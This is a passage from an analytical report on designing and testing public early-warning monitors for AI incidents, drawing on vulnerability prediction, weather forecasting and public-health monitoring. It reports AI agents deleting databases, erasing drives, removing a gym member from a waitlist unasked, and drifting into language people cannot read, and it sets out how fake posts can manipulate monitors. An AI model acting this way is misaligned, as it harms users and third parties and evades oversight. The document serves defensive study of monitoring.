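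Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, tested what such flooding would do to a system that used real Twitter data to predict which software flaws criminals would exploit. Criminals could gain by hiding the flaw they use among many others or by making defenders waste time on harmless ones.

Sabottke and colleagues collected 287,717 tweets from February 2014 to January 2015 that named a flaw by its number in the public CVE catalogue. For ground truth, they used the signatures that the security company Symantec uses to recognise attacks. These showed attacks on 77 of the flaws disclosed in that period, or 1.3%. The classifier flagged a flaw if a weighted sum of 67 features was high enough. The features included words such as "exploit" and "patch", the number of reposts, the age of the accounts, and details from public databases of flaws.

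Using only the standard severity score gave a precision below 9%. The classifier reached 45% and, at that setting, flagged exploited flaws a median of two days before Symantec's first signature. The first tweets appeared a median of ten days before the signature, but they usually contained too little information to show that anyone was exploiting the flaw. In about 20% of cases, the first tweet came after the signature, so no early warning was possible. The classifier flagged Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, three hours after the first tweet, while Symantec's signature came two days after that tweet. With precision lowered to about 25%, the classifier took ten minutes.

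They then simulated three attackers who added fake tweets to the data used for both training and testing.

| Attacker | Method | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blabbering | Posts random flaw numbers with random security words | Never below 50%, even with 1 million fake tweets |
| Word copycat | Knows the features and the ground truth, and makes tweets about exploited and harmless flaws use the same words | Falls to 30% |
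| Full copycat | Also gives the fake accounts convincing numbers of friends, followers and posts | Falls to about 20% with more than 300,000 fake tweets |

Attackers' knowledge therefore increased the damage far more than the volume of their tweets did. Even under the full copycat attack, the classifier remained more precise than the severity score, because fake tweets couldn't change the features from the databases. The attack was also cheap. In February 2015, 1,000 ready-made Twitter accounts cost $17. At that rate, the basic price of 15,000 accounts was less than $300, and the eight needed to set off the alarm in the earlier example would have cost 14 cents.

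However, 300,000 fake tweets are more than everyone else wrote about numbered flaws that year, and a monitoring team would notice them. Targeting a single flaw would be easier, because the median flaw received only 14 tweets and a few dozen fakes could outnumber the real ones. Sabottke and colleagues measured only average precision, which would barely change under such an attack.

Their best defence was a list of 4,335 users whose past tweets had been informative, including computer repairers who tweeted about the latest viruses they saw in their shops. A classifier that used only these users' tweets was about as precise as before and ignored newly bought accounts. But hackers can take over a trusted account, as they did with AP's. The study also mixed earlier and later flaws in its training and test data, and *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability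 Triage* (2026) warns that ignoring the order of events can make such a system look more accurate than it is.

### What has changed since 2015

Some attacks have become easier. Language models can write varied, plausible tweets for almost nothing, and X now sells the verification badge that even the full copycat attacker couldn't obtain.

Prediction systems also depend less on Twitter than they once did. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free public service, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each known flaw in the next 30 days. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe its third version, in which only three of 1,477 features count tweets. When they trained it on past data and tested it on the following month, its precision was 78.5% and its recall 67.8%. Those figures aren't comparable with the 2015 results,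 because EPSS also covers older flaws that criminals have been attacking for years.

EPSS version 3 did not filter out bots. Jacobs and colleagues knew of no attempts to manipulate it and expected its many sources to limit the effect of any attempt, but left a detailed test for later. Ikar (2024) describes a test for the security company Morphisec in *Exploiting Trusted Systems*. Ikar chose an obscure flaw from 2017, posted tweets about it written by ChatGPT, and published an empty file on GitHub as a supposed exploit. The predicted chance of attack rose from 0.1 to 0.14 (evidently per cent), and the flaw moved from the 41st percentile to the 51st.

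The score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier, so the fakes probably caused the rise. But Ikar tested only one flaw and added both kinds of fake evidence at the same time, so we can't tell whether the tweets had any effect. A score of 0.14% also wouldn't have changed anyone's priorities, because the best balance of precision and recall for version 3 came from patching flaws that scored 36% or more.

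EPSS version 4 added mentions from hundreds of websites, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. This makes manipulation harder only if the sites don't copy from each other. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, is better at recognising which published code is dangerous. That should help against tricks like Ikar's, although EPSS doesn't verify that such code works, according to *FORGE* (2026). On the company's own scale, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.025, accuracy rose from 0.514 to 0.633. The announcement doesn't include a test of how version 5 performs when someone tries to manipulate it.

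### Deleting it

Sabottke and colleagues assumed that attackers could add tweets but not remove other people's. That is true of an outsider on X, but anyone who runs a site or gains control of it can remove posts. During Moltbook's security failure, anyone could have rewritten an embarrassing post without its author's knowledge. People also delete their own posts out of regret or under pressure from an employer.

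Deleting posts can destroy a warning even when nobody intends to mislead. The moderator who removed the agents' messages from the German wiki was tidying up, and most of the requests to Grok that Reuters counted soon disappeared. The best defence is to save a dated copy as soon as a post looks relevant, preferably with a second organisation that can confirm the date. However, an archive also keeps posts that people have good reasons to withdraw, such as a screenshot showing a customer's name.

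### Leaving no evidence

Confidentiality agreements can keep people from posting at all. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After press reports, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Such agreements benefit the company and silence the people who could recognise a failure or a capability jump first.

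Researchers who find a software flaw often protect the public by agreeing with its maker to keep it secret until a repair is ready, so that criminals don't learn of it first. Sabottke and colleagues found that of about 5,900 flaws, only 47 seemed to appear on Twitter before their official disclosure, and 11 of those were typing errors by users who meant a different flaw. In 13 cases, someone had leaked confidential information, and in another 13, the people involved had disagreed about the disclosure date. The search would have missed leaks that didn't give the flaw's number, but the secrecy usually held, so the public got no early warning.

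The best remedy for harmful secrecy is a legal right to report it. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Their warnings don't necessarily become public.

Vague language can hide information in a public text. Some official descriptions of software flaws identify the means of attack only as "unspecified vectors". Sabottke and colleagues found that, among the Microsoft and Adobe flaws that let an attacker run code, 39 had real attacks but only 14 had a published demonstration. They suggest that vague descriptions keep outsiders from writing demonstrations but don't stop experienced attackers. If so, the vagueness hinders defenders more than criminals.

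Code words defeat a keyword search while the intended readers still understand them. AI systems can also develop language that outsiders can't read, without any intent to hide meaning. Kahn describes a 2017 experiment in which Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls without rewarding them for using proper English. The bots drifted into phrases like "i i can i i i everything else", which carried information about the deal but looked like gibberish to people. The agents on Moltbook weren't in training, so their talk of a secret language is no evidence that they had one. They were more likely imitating science fiction and old news stories about the Facebook bots.

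The best defence against coded language is to watch behaviour as well as words. The flood of edits that OpenAI's agents made to the German wiki would have stood out in any language. EPSS also uses data from network sensors, including decoy computers that record attempts to break in, so criminals can't conceal attacks from it just by staying quiet on forums. But outsiders can't measure traffic on a private network or inside an AI company.

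### What the defences cost

Each authenticity check also removes some true reports, and the alarm example can show how much delay this causes. Suppose that among people who report a failure, half answer a message within a day, 10% link to the conversation on the AI company's site, and 18% have an established account. The 18% is the share of Moltbook authors who met Li's minimum of five posts. Each alarm threshold in the table is as low as possible while allowing at most about one chance alarm every 870 days. Times in the last column start when the true number of reports jumps from two to ten a day.

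| Reports that count | Alarm set at | Fakes needed on a typical day | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All credible ones | 8 | 6 | 1.3 days |
| Those whose authors answer a message | 6 | 5, from people who also answer | 3.6 days |
| Those from established accounts | 4 | 4, from established accounts | 9 days |
| Those with a link to the conversation | 3 | 3, with staged conversations | 12 days |

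A manipulator needs fewer fake reports to trigger the alarm under the stricter filters, because so few real reports pass them that the alarm threshold has to be set lower. These filters help only if they make each fake much harder to produce. Old accounts take time or money to obtain, but a determined manipulator needs only four of them.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues trust links to shared conversations most, but a user can still provoke a chatbot into misbehaving and present the result as spontaneous, though a reader of the whole conversation will often see how it happened. A bigger problem is that these links cover only conversations with chatbots, whereas users usually document an agent's actions on their own computer with screenshots. A monitor that accepted only links would miss many of the deleted databases and erased drives that make agents worth monitoring.

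Filtering by account history can also exclude real reports, because the victim of a serious failure may never have posted about AI before. Requiring a second, independent witness excludes any failure that only one person saw. Contacting the reporter is more flexible, since a person who has really lost a database can usually supply logs, dates and the name of a colleague. But it takes staff time, and an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement may not be free to reply.

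Staff can avoid much of the delay by counting every credible report and making these checks only after an alert. But then anyone with six fake accounts can keep them busy, and a real failure may occur while they are investigating a false one. Whether there is time for even a day of checking depends on the case. It would have used up half of the two-day lead from Jason Lemkin's report about Replit, but less than 1% of the 105-day lead from the messages on the German wiki.

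## How should a warning system be designed and tested?

An alarm has value only if somebody can do something about it, so the design of a warning system should start with the possible responses. Weather forecasters use the *cost-loss rule* to choose between them. If a response costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* when the event is real, it is worthwhile when the probability *p* of a real event is high enough:

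*p* > *C* / *L*

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth as much as the damage it prevents. It is worth taking whenever the probability of the damage exceeds 10%, even if most alarms turn out to be false.

Suppose users' posts suggest that a coding agent has a fault that deletes customers' data, and there is a 5% chance that the fault is real and widespread. If it is, customers will lose $10 million before the company finds the fault itself. Withdrawing the model would prevent that loss but cost $4 million. An analyst can spend two hours investigating the posts, at a cost of $200. If the fault is real, the analyst has a 10% chance of confirming it in that time. Once it was confirmed, the company would withdraw the model and save a net $6 million. The check therefore saves an average of $600,000 when the fault is real. The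 table compares each response with doing nothing.

| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if the fault is real | Probability needed | Justified at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst spends two hours on the posts | $200 | $600,000 | 0.03% | Yes |
| The company makes the agent ask before it deletes anything | $200,000 | $8 million | 2.5% | Yes |
| The company withdraws the model | $4 million | $10 million | 40% | No |

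To justify withdrawal, the analyst would need evidence that is about 13 times as likely to appear if the fault is real as if it isn't. Matching logs from two unconnected customers might be enough.

The answer also depends on who bears the loss. If the company expects to pay for only $2 million of the damage, withdrawing the model costs it more than it could save, even if the fault is certain. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore wait too long, which is a reason to give a regulator some say in the decision.

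For a long series of alarms, precision, the share of alarms that are real, replaces *p*. A filter with a precision of just under 1%, like the one in the first section's example, is good enough to justify two-hour checks but not nearly good enough to justify withdrawals. Because different responses need different probabilities, a monitoring team should publish its estimated probability with each alarm. In Palmer and Richardson's rainfall example, a single yes-or-no forecast had no value for users with very high or very low cost-loss ratios, while probabilities helped a much wider range of users.

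### Rare disasters and false alarms

The cost-loss rule minimises the average loss, but a government may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, models daily warnings of a hazard that occurs about once a month, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the damage. The average loss is lowest when the system gives a false alarm on 8% of quiet days, but the best rate for limiting damage in the worst months is 23%. By Stephenson's formula, the system catches about 48% of events at the lower rate and 75% at the higher one.

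Stephenson also finds that for extremely rare events, warnings beat doing nothing on average only if the warnings are much rarer than the events. That result assumes the system catches a shrinking share of events as they become rarer, as forecasts of extreme weather typically do. The result needn't apply to detecting an AI failure that has already happened, because one user's log can show even a very rare fault.

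People may also stop responding after too many false alarms. In Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, six villagers lose an hour's work worth $60 by answering a cry of "wolf" and could save sheep worth $600. They should respond if the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, the ratio of the cost to the possible loss, but Aesop's villagers give up after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith then assume that the share of people who respond rises in step with the probability required for a warning. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and responding costs almost nothing, the best threshold is about 58%, whereas the cost-to-loss ratio alone would put it near zero.

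Nobody has measured how false alarms about AI affect people's willingness to respond, so the 58% is only an illustration. Raising the threshold also reduced the expected cost by less than 5% in Roulston and Smith's calculations for rare events and very impatient users. A better solution is to set different thresholds for different audiences. Analysts whose job is to check weak signals can work with a low threshold, while warnings to the public or demands that a company withdraw a product should require much stronger evidence.

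### Five stages from post to response

The different costs suggest a design in five stages, each more expensive than the last and applied to fewer cases:

1. Software collects posts broadly, including short ones and comments.
2. A language model removes irrelevant posts, groups the rest by event and ranks the events.
3. People read the highest-ranked reports and a random sample of rejected posts.
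4. Staff contact the person who posted and the company.
5. Someone with authority decides on a response.

A small team could manage this work. By the end of their study of X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues were finding about ten incidents a day. Spending two hours on each would take 20 hours a day, or the work of about three people. The team would also have to read rejected posts to estimate how many real reports the software misses.

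The fourth stage guards against treating a rumour as an event. The OECD's monitor has an entry for July 9, 2026, titled "AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs at Software Company". Its source is a viral Reddit post claiming that an unnamed mid-sized company had dismissed over 90% of its developers. The claim may be true, but the title presents it as fact. A reviewer could have asked the poster in confidence for the company's name and some proof before publishing.

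A reporting form would make this stage easier. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues offer as a comparison, lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines. A similar form for AI could collect the log, the model's version and the permissions the user had granted. Users could also agree in advance to a follow-up call. Few people will know about such a form when something goes wrong, so it could only supplement a search of public posts.

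Before contacting the company, staff should save the evidence and record their own assessment, so that they still have proof the warning was correct if the company quietly fixes the problem. They should then ask a question the company can answer from its records, such as how many other accounts show the same sequence of commands.

At the last stage, a government's options range from meeting with the developer to using emergency powers, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale for deciding how strongly to respond. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, level 3 a consistent pattern across several uses, and level 4 widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm. Level 5 means control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work.

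The levels need a rule for incidents that show signs of more than one level. For example, if an agent erases one customer's drive, the measurable harm is a sign of level 4, but the fact that the incident is isolated is a sign of level 2. A simple solution is to score severity and spread separately, then apply the cost-loss rule to each possible response.

### How Delphi's reviewers stopped relying on alarms

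The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University monitors public health data such as cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Its system handles up to 5 million data points a day, and its reviewers look for both outbreaks and errors in the data. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group first tried conventional alarms, which went off when a number was too far from its recent average. These alarms produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The reviewers stopped using them and went back to checking charts by hand, often guided by news reports, and they missed events in smaller regions.

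With a fixed threshold, reviewers also couldn't tell whether a day with few interesting alerts meant that nothing was happening or that the threshold was badly set. The group therefore replaced alarms with a ranking. Software compares each data point with its expected value and lists the most surprising first. Reviewers work down the list, compare each item with data from neighbouring and larger regions, record its type and severity, and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth their time.

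People make the final judgement because they have information the software lacks. A jump in hospital admissions may look like an outbreak when a new policy has only changed how hospitals count patients. A system that monitors AI incidents also needs human judgement, since a jump in complaints may follow a price rise or a popular joke.

Joshi and colleagues registered their measures in advance and tested the system for three months. Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as when searching by hand, with up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. The ranking alone, shown on a bare web page, accounted for much of the gain. With the full system, which added maps, filters and context, reviewers were five times as fast as with the ranking alone according to the paper's results, or six times according to its conclusion. Reviewers also combined separate events into larger patterns,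 such as repeated spikes in respiratory illness across Puerto Rico.

The test had just three reviewers, some of whom had helped design the system. A warning system needs more than speed, and Joshi and colleagues didn't measure how many real events the reviewers missed or whether they found outbreaks sooner than health departments did. The reviewers corrected none of their records during the test, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because no independent person checked all the records. The test does show that a few people can keep up with millions of data points if software decides which ones they read first.

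For AI incidents, the expected number of complaints would be the hardest thing to estimate, because a new coding agent has no past data, whereas health data go back years for each county. A monitoring team could instead rank reports by severity and strength of evidence, and compare complaint counts with past counts only for products that have been on sale for several months.

### A fair test

Searching old posts after an incident makes any method look good, because the researchers already know what to look for. In a fair test, the monitoring team commits to its alarms before anyone knows the outcome. It can publish each alarm immediately, or keep the text secret and publish a *hash*, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one word changes the code, so when the team later reveals the alarm, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is the original. The team should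 add a random string to each alarm before hashing it, so that nobody can discover the contents by checking guesses against the hash. It should also number the alarms, so that it can't reveal only the successful ones without leaving visible gaps.

Sealing also lets the team warn a company privately without accusing it in public. If the company then prevents the harm, scorers need a rule for deciding whether the warning was correct. For example, they could check the company's logs to see whether the fault existed when the warning went out.

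The team must also define the events beforehand, including the kind of system, the harm that counts and the period, and could use Mengesha and colleagues' four-part question to do so. Outsiders should then compile the list of real events without seeing the alarms, as MITRE's analysts did for protests. They should also draw a random sample from company records, because news reports alone would make a poor list.

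Finally, the monitor needs simple rivals. One is a free news alert for phrases such as "AI agent deleted", and another is the assumption that this month will have as many incidents as last month. Palmer and Richardson describe a score that puts such rivals on a common scale:

value = (loss without warnings − loss with the monitor) / (loss without warnings − loss with perfect warnings)

A perfect monitor scores 1, and a useless one scores 0 or less. Suppose 48 failures occur in a year, each causing $100,000 in damage unless somebody takes a $10,000 precaution.

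| | Alarms | Failures caught in time | Total loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 0 | 0 | $4.80 million | 0 |
| News alert | 15 | 12 | $3.75 million | 0.24 |
| Monitor of users' posts | 40 | 24 | $2.80 million | 0.46 |
| Perfect warnings | 48 | 48 | $0.48 million | 1 |

The news alert has higher precision than the monitor, at 80% compared with 60%, but the monitor is worth nearly twice as much because it catches more failures. The comparison would still be uncertain after a year, because with 48 failures, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

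Testers should publish a monitor's average lead time both for the failures it caught and for all failures, counting misses as zero days. If a monitor catches ten of the 48 failures 20 days early and misses the rest, the first average is 20 days and the second is about four.

No AI incident monitor appears to have published a test of this kind. The closest example comes from forecasting, where Metaculus already meets all four requirements.

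| | Alarms or forecasts fixed in advance | Events defined beforehand | Scored by others | Compared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues' search of X | No | Partly, the team refined its scoring instructions during testing | No | Only with the growth in other posts |
| Rowe and colleagues' study of Reddit | No | No, the categories came from the posts | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Public, numbered entries, but mostly after news reports | Yes | Once, for self-driving cars | No |
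| OECD's monitor | Public, dated entries, but after news reports | Yes | No published test | No |
| Metaculus contests | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the organisers | Yes, with professional forecasters |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues couldn't have scored their first posts live with the model they used, because the posts date from October 2025 and the model came out in February 2026. Their project, now the Loss of Control Observatory, has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). It could therefore begin a proper test with little extra work by sealing each day's ranked list.

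### Access, language and privacy

Collecting posts is affordable, but platforms can change their prices or refuse access, so current figures show only the scale of the cost. In 2023, X introduced a plan that cost $5,000 a month for up to a million posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 670,000 a month, so five months of data would have cost $25,000 at that price. Reddit began charging heavy users 24 cents per 1,000 requests the same year. At that rate, checking 1,000 forums every five minutes would cost about $69 a day, if Reddit allowed it. A monitor that relies on X would also depend on one of the companies it watches, because X's owner sells the Grok chatbot.

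The Digital Services Act offers another route by requiring very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks in the EU. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Researchers with a legal right to data may therefore still not get it in time for an early warning.

The platforms' terms have also required data users to remove posts that their authors delete. This protects people who change their minds, but it can destroy evidence. A monitoring team could keep only a hash of a deleted post, which would let it verify any copy that the author or someone else still had.

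A monitor that covers several languages should report its results for each one. If it catches 90% of relevant posts in English but only 30% in Spanish, and a tenth of the posts are in Spanish, its overall recall is 84%, which hides the poor result in Spanish. Language models can read many languages, but other parts of the system may not handle them. For example, the software that Shaffer Shane and colleagues used to group duplicate posts had a list of common words to ignore in English but none for other languages. EMBERS missed the scale of Brazilian protests after a similar shortcut. Many people also complain in private messaging groups, which no public monitor should enter without permission.

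Even a public post can contain private information. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames before analysts saw the posts, and they used only language models that don't retain the posts for training. They reasoned that people had shared these incidents to draw attention to them. But their published examples include the posts' ID numbers and links, which lead back to the people who wrote them. Most of those people probably don't mind readers seeing a complaint about a coding agent. Publishing the same details would be harder to defend for the Reddit posts about psychological distress.

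Removing names altogether isn't practical, since staff may need to contact the person who wrote a post. A reasonable compromise is to store identities separately from the posts, let only the staff who make contact see them, and delete them after a fixed period. Published examples can paraphrase a post unless its author agrees to a link.

### Who has to respond?

Even an early, accurate warning can be useless if it reaches nobody with a duty to act. The Loss of Control Observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, The News International reports, but neither the Observatory nor its funder, the UK's AI Security Institute, can compel them to do so. The Institute was set up as a research body rather than a regulator.

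Governments could require each large AI company to name a contact for outside warnings, acknowledge serious warnings within a day and explain in writing what it found. The monitoring team would also need a regulator to contact if a company didn't reply. The regulator should accept reports below the threshold at which the law requires companies to report, because a warning is most useful before 50 people have died or a billion dollars has been lost. To limit weak complaints, companies could be required to respond only to warnings that reviewers have already checked.

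### What staff, logs and legal reports can add

Public monitoring competes for money and attention with three sources that outsiders can't read. Each has access to something the others lack.

Employees can describe plans, doubts and near misses before a product is released. Aviation has a reporting scheme that encourages this kind of disclosure. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and close calls. It removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar scheme could have helped the OpenAI staff who reportedly met resistance when they tried to widen the company's investigation. Employees could also give the earliest warning of a capability jump, since they see test results before a release. But only a handful of people may know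 about a particular test, so removing a name may not hide who reported it.

*Telemetry*, the data that a company's systems record automatically, is the best source for estimating rates because it includes uses in which nothing went wrong. It can also reveal actions that no user noticed. The News International describes an OpenClaw agent that removed another gym member from a waiting list to get its user a place in a morning class. The user hadn't asked for this, and the other member would have had no reason to suspect an AI agent. A log of the agent's actions could show the removal.

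A company can also act on telemetry immediately. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by late September 2026, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. But companies decide what to look for and what to disclose, and they receive no logs from open models that other people run on their own computers.

Mandatory reports are the best basis for an official count of incidents, if the law covers everyday failures as well as catastrophes. They don't depend on a company's goodwill or a user's decision to post, and a regulator can demand the same facts from every company, investigate missing reports and punish false ones. Current law is far from supporting such a count. Mengesha and colleagues point out that European incident reports go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to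 monitor their products after sale but doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

Public monitoring does not require permission from the company whose product failed. It can cover every developer, including those that keep poor records, and journalists or researchers can check the evidence themselves. It is also the only one of the four that could have exposed the German wiki while OpenAI stayed silent.

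A regulator could use it to check the other three. Suppose reviewers confirm 30 separate database deletions by one coding agent in three months, but the agent's developer has recorded only 20. The developer's records must be missing at least ten, no matter how few of its customers post about deletions in public.
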